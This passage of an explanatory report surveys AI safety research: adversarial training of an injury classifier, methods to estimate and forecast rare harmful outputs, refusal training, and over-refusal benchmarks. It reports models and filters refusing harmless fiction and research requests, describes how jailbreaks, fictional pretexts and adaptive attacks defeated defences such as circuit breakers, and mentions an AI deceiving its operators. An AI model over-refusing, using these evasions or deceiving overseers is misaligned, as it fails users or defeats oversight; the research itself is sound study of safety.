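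The team also retrained the classifier too rarely. They updated it only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool to collect training data, and many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it. If the team had collected the data in many small batches and retrained the classifier after each one, a trick might have stopped working soon after someone discovered it, and contractors would have had to look for different weaknesses.

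The team also suspected that much of the project's main positive result, the doubling of attack time, came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Passages that people have edited word by word to lower a score tend to read oddly, and a classifier can learn to flag odd text without getting any better at detecting injuries. This would slow the same kind of attack but do little against a new one. More rounds might have helped here too, because once the classifier blocked anything that looked adversarial, attackers would have had to write failures that resembled ordinary stories.

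The last diagnosis was that the task let the classifier fail simply by misunderstanding a scene. A larger model would have made fewer such mistakes, but the researchers would not have learned much from this about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The failures that worried the team most require skill. An AI system has to be very capable to break into its own data centre and feed false information to its operators, and a system that capable should also be able to refrain from doing so.

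To study that kind of failure, the team proposed counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself instead of pairing it with a classifier. A weak generator would then almost never fail, because it could describe an injury vividly only by luck. A generator that did fail would have learned something about how people describe injuries, and could hopefully learn to avoid such descriptions. The team said it was not yet clear whether this would work so neatly in practice.

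The proposal fits the concern about what a capable system might do on its own initiative, but it helps less against people who deliberately misuse a model. A content filter has to understand whatever an attacker gets the generator to write, so misunderstanding is still a serious weakness in that case.

The team concluded that nobody should expect to achieve robustness in difficult settings while making many mistakes. It did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails, because better choices during training might have given a better result. It moved on to simpler tasks in which a program could check for failures, partly to find out whether training has to include the worst failures and how often a model needs updating. When a reader asked why the team did not fix the injury project instead, a member replied that this would mean practically starting again, and that the team would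 learn faster from simpler tasks.

### Objections to the project

In a comment under the reappraisal, Quintin Pope reported giving the exploding-eyes passage to GPT-3, the much larger model that had produced the paraphrases. GPT-3 missed the injury when he simply asked whether the text contained violence or injury, but found it when he told it to go through the text step by step. A filter based on a larger model, with room to reason before answering, might therefore have avoided the failure.

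The team answered that a different model's success was unsurprising, since the researcher had built the passage to defeat one particular classifier. They were asking how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the model actually in use. Pope replied that GPT-3 had also failed when asked directly, so its success came from the reasoning, and that he would be interested to see how hard such a system was to attack. His evidence was a single passage and a prompt that he had adjusted slightly to get reliable answers. It suggests a way to improve the filter's understanding but doesn't show how hard the improved filter would be to attack.

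Outside critics argued in March 2023 that the project's failure was "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers, but the best defence on a standard benchmark still classified fewer than half of images correctly when attackers could make barely visible changes. The injury project let attackers write anything they liked, which is harder to defend against, and the critics saw no new idea in it that would make success likely. They thought the project could have saved considerable time and money by reading earlier research more thoroughly and talking to specialists.

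One of Redwood's academic advisers replied that people can tell such a story about any ambitious project after it fails, and that research often succeeds by trying things others have dismissed. But he agreed that the design was too ambitious in combining unrestricted attacks with a definition of failure that only people could apply. He thought the second difficulty was somewhat arbitrary, and he would have started with the simplest version of the unrestricted problem. The critics then clarified that they objected to the execution, not the choice of problem. Both sides ended up close to the team's own decision to move to tasks that a program could check.

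### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The measurement problem remained. Ziegler and colleagues had called random sampling "very expensive" for highly reliable classifiers and suggested borrowing statistical methods for rare events. Two years later, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the task in general terms. Given a model *M*, a distribution *D* of inputs and a test *C* that is 1 for a bad output and 0 otherwise, the aim is to estimate

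Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

even when the probability is too small for random sampling to find any examples.

The researchers tested four methods on very small language models with one, two or four layers. The "bad" output was a particular next token. The models always chose the token with the highest logit, the raw score behind its probability, so all the randomness was in the inputs. These came from eight artificial distributions, such as random strings of Python code or English words. For each distribution, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities and chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods then estimated those probabilities using only 65,536 runs of the model.

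Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution *q* that makes the bad output more common and then corrects for having done so. If *p*(*x*) is the original probability of an input, then

Pr[bad output] = average over x from q of (p(x)/q(x)) · C(M(x))

Suppose failures make up one in a million ordinary inputs, and a tester finds a distribution *q* in which they make up half. If *q* makes each failing input 500,000 times as likely as it is among ordinary inputs, each failure in the sample is given a weight of 1/500,000. Multiplying one half by 1/500,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it.

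The difficulty is finding a good *q*. One method uses gradients to work out how much each token, at each position, tends to raise the target's logit, then makes the helpful tokens more common. It treats positions separately, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination of tokens. The other method takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit, so it can detect these combined effects. The gradient method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

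Both methods have to find inputs that actually fail, and if they find none, they estimate the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Their main version records the activations for *n* ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts *a* and *b*, and recombines the parts from different inputs:

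estimate = share of pairs (i, j) for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ would produce the bad output

This gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones, enough to contain events that occur once in a billion inputs. The method is valid if the two parts are independent. The other extrapolation method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

The researchers scored each estimate *q* of a true probability *p* with a formula based on their ratio:

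D(p, q) = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Importance sampling did best by this measure, followed by recombining activations. The bell curve did barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

Wu and Hilton were still interested in the activation methods because a developer who can estimate the probability of a failure can also train the model to lower that estimate. With importance sampling, this means finding failing inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training with its usual difficulties. An activation method, however, might make a failure less likely even when nobody can find an input that causes it. To show that estimating can be easier than searching, they give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces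 a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of each code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

The setting was very different from a deployed filter. The tokens in each input were independent, unlike those in real sentences, and anyone worried about a single output token could block it. The result also depends on *D*, so an accurate estimate for ordinary prompts would not show how often a system fails on prompts an attacker chooses.

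### Newer estimators

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same small models and found problems with the earlier estimates. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. They also objected that Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer facing a real rare failure would not have.

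Their own method adapts multilevel splitting, the technique that Ziegler and colleagues had suggested for measuring reliability. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If *s* measures how close an activation is to producing the bad output, and *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are increasingly demanding levels, then

Pr(bad output) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × …

Nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, have a combined probability of one in a billion. At each level, the algorithm discards the activations below that level, copies the rest and makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that would put a copy below the level. A statistical model of typical activations keeps the copies realistic.

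With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, recombination did better because it mostly overestimated. A developer deciding whether a system is safe enough to release may prefer an estimate that errs in that direction. Splitting also produced some large underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu traced to flaws in the model of typical activations.

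Filters have to deal with whole passages, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied complete continuations in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They borrowed methods that physicists use to study unlikely events in molecules. Their procedure repeatedly cuts a continuation at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours rare text. It then corrects for this bias, as importance sampling does. They used it to estimate how often an eight-million-weight model that writes simple children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Measuring injury this way would be harder because a judge would have to assess every continuation, whereas a formula can measure readability instantly.

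### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how a developer could use a few hundred test prompts to predict the results of many thousands. A prompt that produces a refusal in a test may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. A developer can measure this for every prompt, even if the test produces no harmful answers, and the highest probabilities in a small test help to predict the highest in a larger one.

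To extrapolate, they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, suggests that at the high end the scores often follow a simple pattern. If *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. For the worst prompt in *n*, *S* is about 1/*n*, so its predicted score is

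ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and its predicted probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))). The slope *a* is negative, so the score rises as *n* grows.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which here is two-thirds.

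| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024 with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for much larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most tests, they measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence or a key word in it, since a model can compute that directly without generating thousands of answers.

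They forecast three quantities. One was the elicitation probability of the worst prompt. Another was the share of prompts above some chosen probability. The third was the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt gets a single try:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The total risk can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

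| Forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error using a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, all test sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, so these forecasts are rough, though many were more accurate than that. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the worst prompt's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it is less likely to give developers false reassurance.

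A smaller experiment measured something closer to what a filter has to catch. The researchers drew 100 to 500 complete answers for each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether they contained a key word from the harmful instructions. The average error for the worst prompt fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of tries. But a key word can appear in a useless answer, and these probabilities were large enough to measure by ordinary sampling.

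Jones and colleagues assumed in every test that future prompts would resemble the test prompts. They acknowledge that real attackers may change their approach in response to the model, and the method doesn't account for this. Their largest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would be too expensive.

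### The risk hidden in a single prompt

Forecasts of this kind need a good estimate of each prompt's elicitation probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much checking a single answer can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak and compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

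| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged whether the answers were harmful, and at this scale even its rare errors matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for about 63% of requests. The judge can't have been that unreliable on every model, since 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B led to no flagged answers. But the lowest estimated probabilities still depend on the judge's accuracy, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

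Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling on the answers. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe one. If the two models differ too much, a few answers get very large weights and make the estimate unstable, so the researchers searched for an unsafe version that stayed close to the original. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers usually lack.

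They then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to create jailbreaks. Some rewordings changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst of the 25 rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B from one in 5,000 to 45%. That change is not typical, but a user could use such wording by accident. A test that tries each request in only one form can miss most of the risk.

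Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts. If a share *F*(*τ*) of test prompts has a risk no higher than *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds *τ* is 1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ. They estimated *F* from 30% of the 7,725 reworded prompts, and the forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70%. Because they split the prompts at random, wordings of the same request could end up in both groups. This made the test easier than predicting the risk from new kinds of request.

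## Refusal training, and why fiction is a hard case for it

The injury filter left its generator unchanged. From 2022 to 2024, chatbot developers put much of their effort into training the generator itself to decline harmful requests. This worked well on blunt requests. But the models learned to refuse requests based largely on how they looked, and many legitimate requests for fiction look harmful.

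### Teaching a model to decline

Developers usually trained models to refuse in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on example conversations, some of which contained a harmful request followed by a polite refusal. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and people ranked or scored them. The developers trained another model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjusted the original model so that its answers received higher predicted scores.

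Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had an AI model make many of the judgements about harm, guided by written principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful". In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) objected that principles this general leave the AI judge to decide what counts as harmful. Human judges also fill gaps in their instructions. In one of the team's OpenAI experiments, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

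A small imbalance in the training examples can make a model refuse harmless prompts. Mu and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which only 1% of the examples concerned safety. Annotators had rated sets of possible answers to the harmless prompts, but only a third of these sets included a refusal as an example of a bad answer. Across the safety data, refusals therefore appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The generator trained on those scores had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the test set. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a refusal, labeled as a bad answer, to the set for every harmless prompt.

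Refusals from this period were often formulaic. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, examined 144 GPT-4o refusals that gave no reason and found that 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and usually give a reason.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues wanted to write down the desired behaviour in detail and reward it directly, without turning it into thousands of human ratings. They started with a content policy that sorted requests into categories and a behaviour policy that specified how the model should respond to each. Requests for criminal advice, hateful content or illegal sexual content called for a brief apology and a refusal. The model was to give someone who wanted to harm themselves a sympathetic reply that declined to provide methods. It was supposed to comply with acceptable requests on the same subjects, including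 one for a story in which the main character dies by suicide.

The researchers then broke each kind of response into true-or-false statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". Another language model, the grader, estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. Rules ranked the different combinations of statements. When the model should refuse, for example, a polite refusal ranked above a judgemental one, and both ranked above an answer containing the forbidden material.

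The total reward for an answer *c* to a prompt *p* was

R(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

where *R*_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each *φ*ᵢ is one of the grader's probabilities (or a combination of them), and each *w*ᵢ is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers took pairs of answers in which the rules ranked *a* above *b*, and minimised the average of

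max(0, 1 + R(p, b) − R(p, a))

The penalty is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. For example, if the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal at 0.2 and a set of criminal instructions at 0.9, the penalty is 1.7. If the weighted rules then add 1.0 to the refusal and subtract 1.5 from the instructions, the totals become 1.2 and −0.6, and the penalty falls to zero.

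The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to refine the grader's instructions, and generated the rest of the training data automatically. The grader had to be a strong model. The largest one they tried classified 93.6% of the statements correctly on average, and the smallest 43.8%.

They compared the result with a model trained only for helpfulness and with one trained on the corrected human ratings. Researchers judged the models' responses to 283 harmless prompts and 70 that called for a refusal, without knowing which model had written each response.

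| Training | Answers free of forbidden content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance, but not the safest model. Compared with human ratings, they gained about 12 percentage points on harmless requests and lost almost 3 on safety. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage the extra unsafe answers could do, as with setting a filter's threshold.

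### Reasoning over a written policy

With either kind of reward, the generator never receives the policy itself, so it has to infer the rules from scores. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* described a way to teach the model the text of the policy. The method relies on a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers.

OpenAI first trained such a model to be helpful, without any safety data. The researchers then gave it safety-related prompts with the relevant part of the policy inserted, and recorded its reasoning and answers. A reward model with access to the policy filtered out poor examples. They deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall and apply the rules without seeing them in the prompt. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the answers.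 People wrote the policy but didn't have to write or label the example answers.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user disguised a request for a payment method that police could not trace. The model, o1, worked out the meaning in its chain of thought, compared the request with the policy on wrongdoing, noted that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions that look dangerous.

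Most of the jailbreaks in that comparison predated the method. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that people had designed them for models that did not reason about a policy, and he expected new ones to target the chain of thought. He also warned that the method helps a model apply its rules but does not correct bad rules.

### Same information, different wording

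OpenAI later found a similar problem in its own rules. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave two prompts to o3, another model trained with deliberative alignment. Both asked for the same electrical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. o3 refused the blunter prompt but fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, giving specific components and values.

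The chains of thought show that o3 treated the first prompt as a technical calculation. It identified the second as a request for instructions on using an explosive device, and recalled that the policy forbade this. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, the decision depended on whether a prompt asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Reasoning could help the model judge this better, but two prompts asking for the same information, with the same potential for harm, could still get different answers. OpenAI's later method, safe-completion training, bases the reward on the model's answer instead.

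*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites research in which refusal depended on a single direction in a model's activations. It also cites work suggesting that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. If so, wording could change whether a model refuses without changing its internal estimate of the harm.

The form of the training examples also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on a stock refusal followed by a reason with models trained on the reason alone. The models trained on the reason alone answered more of the harmless prompts that looked harmful. This may be because a model can easily learn to produce a stock sentence whenever it sees alarming words, whereas a reason has to refer to what the user wants.

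### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining or blocking a harmless request. An early test, XSTest, has 250 handwritten prompts, including one asking about Harry Potter's criminal history. By 2024, strong models answered nearly all of them, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for harder ones. A lightly restricted language model wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each as five harmless requests that other models might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless.

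This produced 80,000 prompts. The researchers also assembled a hard set of 1,319 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and tested 32 models on it.

| Model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Those about violence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 57.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 48.5% |
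| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 6.1% |

These rates overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that had already caused refusals. Some of those refusals may also have been justified. Cui and colleagues estimated that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote were actually harmful, and the share could be higher among those that several models refused.

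Models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The newest GPT-3.5 Turbo was much less cautious than the first version, but it refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Adding an instruction to be both helpful and safe made it refuse about 35% more harmful prompts and about 55% more harmless ones.

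In August 2026, Jordan reran the hard set on newer models, along with StrongREJECT, a collection of plainly harmful requests. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models both classified it as one.

| Model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.2%, and 17.4% blocked | 80.8%, and 16.3% blocked |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% | 82.1% |
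| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% | 97.8% |

"Blocked" means a classifier outside the model stopped the request. Nearly three-quarters of the harmless requests that Opus 5 failed to answer were blocked, so retraining the model would not have helped with them. Classifiers also blocked some prompts to GPT-5.6 Sol and the Gemini models, though far fewer, and the table leaves those out.

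The two tables are not strictly comparable, because the judges differed and Cui's team had picked prompts that 2024 models handled poorly. Still, Gemini 3 Flash refused nearly as many harmful requests as Haiku 4.5 and about a fifth as many harmless ones, so a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing everything that looks alarming. On XSTest, none of the six models refused more than 2.8% of prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts.

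Other work from 2026 suggests that the trade-off remains common. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.836 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, close to the figure from two years earlier. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on requests about biological research and scored them with Youden's J, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 85% of harmless ones has a J of only 0.05. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the test but had a J near zero. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

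### Two attempts to change the model from within

In 2024, researchers tried to make refusals harder to defeat by training on a model's activations instead of its prompts. Unlike words, activations can change by tiny amounts, so a program can use gradients to adjust them, as it can with the pixels of an image.

Latent adversarial training uses this directly. Let *f*(*x*) be the activations at some layer for a prompt *x*, and let *g* be the rest of the network. The training problem is

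minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

where *θ* is the model's weights, *y* the desired answer and *L* the error. An inner search finds the small change *δ* to the activations that does most to push the model away from the desired answer. An outer step then trains the model to give that answer anyway. In a version published in July 2024 by Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, the inner search steered the model towards complying with a harmful request, and the outer step trained it to refuse. They reported better resistance to jailbreaks than a strong earlier method of adversarial training, for a small fraction of the computing cost.

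Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in June 2024, do not depend on refusal at all. The aim is to derail the model whenever it begins to produce harmful content, whatever prompt led it there. If *h* stands for the original model's activations on a text and *h′* for those of the model in training, the method minimises

max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text

‖h − h′‖ on ordinary text

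The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Training therefore scrambles the model's representation of harmful text and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. A model trained this way tends to produce nonsense once it starts a forbidden answer. Zou's team reported that circuit breakers cut harmful compliance by 87% in one small open model and 90% in another, under a range of attacks not used in training, with very little loss of general ability.

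Circuit breakers soon did much worse in adaptive tests, in which attackers adjust to the defence. In July 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler attacked the circuit-breaker models by altering the numbers that represent the prompt, which requires access to the weights. Zou's team had tried this kind of attack with little success, but Schwinn and Geisler made a few simple changes to it and succeeded every time, which showed that the models could still produce the harmful material.

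In August 2024, Nathaniel Li, Ziwen Han and colleagues tested several defended models by asking experienced people to attack them through ordinary multi-turn conversation, which doesn't require access to the weights. The defences included circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. The attackers succeeded on over 70% of harmful requests against some defences for which automated, single-message tests had found single-digit success rates. The 2024 methods did make those automated attacks harder, but their first results were a poor guide to how well they would withstand a persistent person.

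### Why fiction is difficult

Fiction often contains things that a safety-trained model has learned to avoid. Crime novels have murders, war novels have wounds, and a convincing villain may hold repulsive views. Writing about these things is legitimate, but someone who wants working instructions for something harmful can also use a story as a pretext and ask for a character to provide them.

While building OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues asked a model to make harmful requests harmless, but it often just moved them into a story. "How to steal a car" became a request for the detailed steps to steal one in a movie, and an answer would be just as useful to a thief. The researchers then told the model to stop using fictional settings. This improved the test prompts, but it also means that OR-Bench provides little evidence about how often models refuse harmless fiction.

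Evidence on that question is thin and mostly comes from projects that were studying something else. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested AI tools for designing interactive stories. A filter stopped Claude Fable 5 from responding to four harmless creative prompts, which it classified as "violative cyber content" on repeated attempts. An image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Across the benchmark, the researchers got past some refusals by trying again and others by adding that the content was fictitious. Adding this helps honest writers, but a system that allows a request because it is labelled fictitious will also allow it when the label is false.

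*EnigmaForge* (2026) hid logic puzzles inside stories. Anthropic's filters blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1 and 176 with Claude Opus 5, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem. Fable 5.1 scored at least 0.91 out of 1 on the few puzzles that reached it, so it could clearly solve them. The filters caused these failures, not refusal training, though either kind of failure leaves a writer without a story.

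Counting refusals also misses milder overcaution. In an example from *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a user asks how to "obliterate an entire city" to win a round of a board game. The model gives some strategic advice, then warns that such moves might violate safety policies on promoting violence. An automated judge recorded the response as a normal answer.

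*Beyond Compliance* (2026) examined whether a refusal could push writers to draw on their own ideas. The study presented 22 creative writers with refusals of innocuous requests like those they might make in their own work. The answer varied with the stage of writing, the writer's beliefs about good writing, and the role the writer wanted the AI to play. A study of this kind can't measure how common unwanted refusals are.

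Real accounts of violence cause similar problems. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of shootings. Although the prompts explained that the work was research, the models refused 44% of the requests on average, most often because they treated the survivors' descriptions as too graphic. The models were reacting to violence in the material rather than to any harm their answers could cause.

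### Rules on gore and graphic violence

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models appear most often in these studies, publish different kinds of rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior", sets out how its models should respond, while Anthropic's usage policy sets out what customers may use its models for.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) firmly prohibits using the models to facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence. The rule on gore is looser. An earlier version, summarised by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, classes gore and erotica as "sensitive content", which a model may produce in appropriate contexts. A model may also transform gory text that the user supplies, for example by translating it.

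Anthropic's wording appears stricter. Archived versions of its usage policy forbid customers from using its models to "promote, trivialize, or depict graphic violence or gratuitous gore". They also forbid violent or gory content inspired by real acts of violence. Neither clause makes an exception for fiction, so a literal reading would cover many war novels. The word "gratuitous" leaves room for gore that serves a story, but it doesn't modify "graphic violence". According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, so the wording may have changed.

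A ban in a usage policy doesn't show how the model will behave. A novelist could break Anthropic's rule with a scene that Claude would write, or follow OpenAI's and still get a refusal. Both sets of rules are far more permissive than the standard in the 2022 injury project, where even a bruise counted as a failure.

Developers' own tests mostly check for the opposite error, unsafe answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, reports that 99.9% of the reasoning version's answers to violence-related jailbreak prompts followed the content policy, compared with 94.8% of the faster version's. The test applied known jailbreaks to a fixed set of requests. A model could score 100% while refusing every story with a death in it, so a novelist can learn very little from the result.

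### A wound and a recipe in one story

Suppose a novelist asks for a chapter in which Mara, a former soldier, builds a bomb in a shed. The bomb goes off early and tears her hand open. The chapter could contain three kinds of material.

| Material | What a reader could do with it | Likely result from the 2022 injury filter | Treatment suited to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's torn hand, in close detail | Nothing, though it may upset them | Block | Write it, as vividly as the scene needs |
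| Her fear, the cold shed, her shaking fingers | Nothing | Pass | Write it |
| Materials, amounts and steps that would really work | Build the bomb | Pass | Leave it out or keep it vague |

One way to tell graphic description from usable instructions is to imagine removing Mara and the plot. The instructions would work just as well outside the novel, while the description of the wound would give nobody a new ability. A graphic scene can also do only limited harm. A reader can stop reading, and a writer who finds the scene excessive can ask for a milder one, but nobody can take back a working recipe once the wrong person has it.

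Technical detail often makes a thriller convincing, but readers judge the scene by whether Mara seems to know what she is doing, and very few could tell whether the amounts were right. The chapter can show her skill through her habits and her irritation at a cheap tool. The novelist loses some realism, but much less than if the model refused to write the chapter.

Models can already make part of this distinction. Jordan took 265 borderline requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, which models had sometimes refused, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model then complied every time. But each of those requests had only one purpose. Mara's chapter mixes harmless and dangerous material in a single request, so a model that can only comply or refuse will either provide the recipe or refuse to write any of the scene.

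## Safe-completion training, introduced in 2025

The model o3 gave opposite responses to two requests for the same fireworks details. Yuan and colleagues concluded that refusal training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent, which a user can disguise. Safe-completion training is their attempt to make the model judge its own answer instead.

OpenAI first used the method in GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. When given the same prompt that o3 had answered, GPT-5 declined to provide specific values or calculations. It suggested that someone planning a legitimate display follow the fire-safety standards, work under a licensed technician and get the electrical limits from the manufacturer. It also offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers and a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. This response would be of little use to an attacker but would give a hobbyist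 much more than a one-line refusal, though less than o3 had given.

### Three ways to respond

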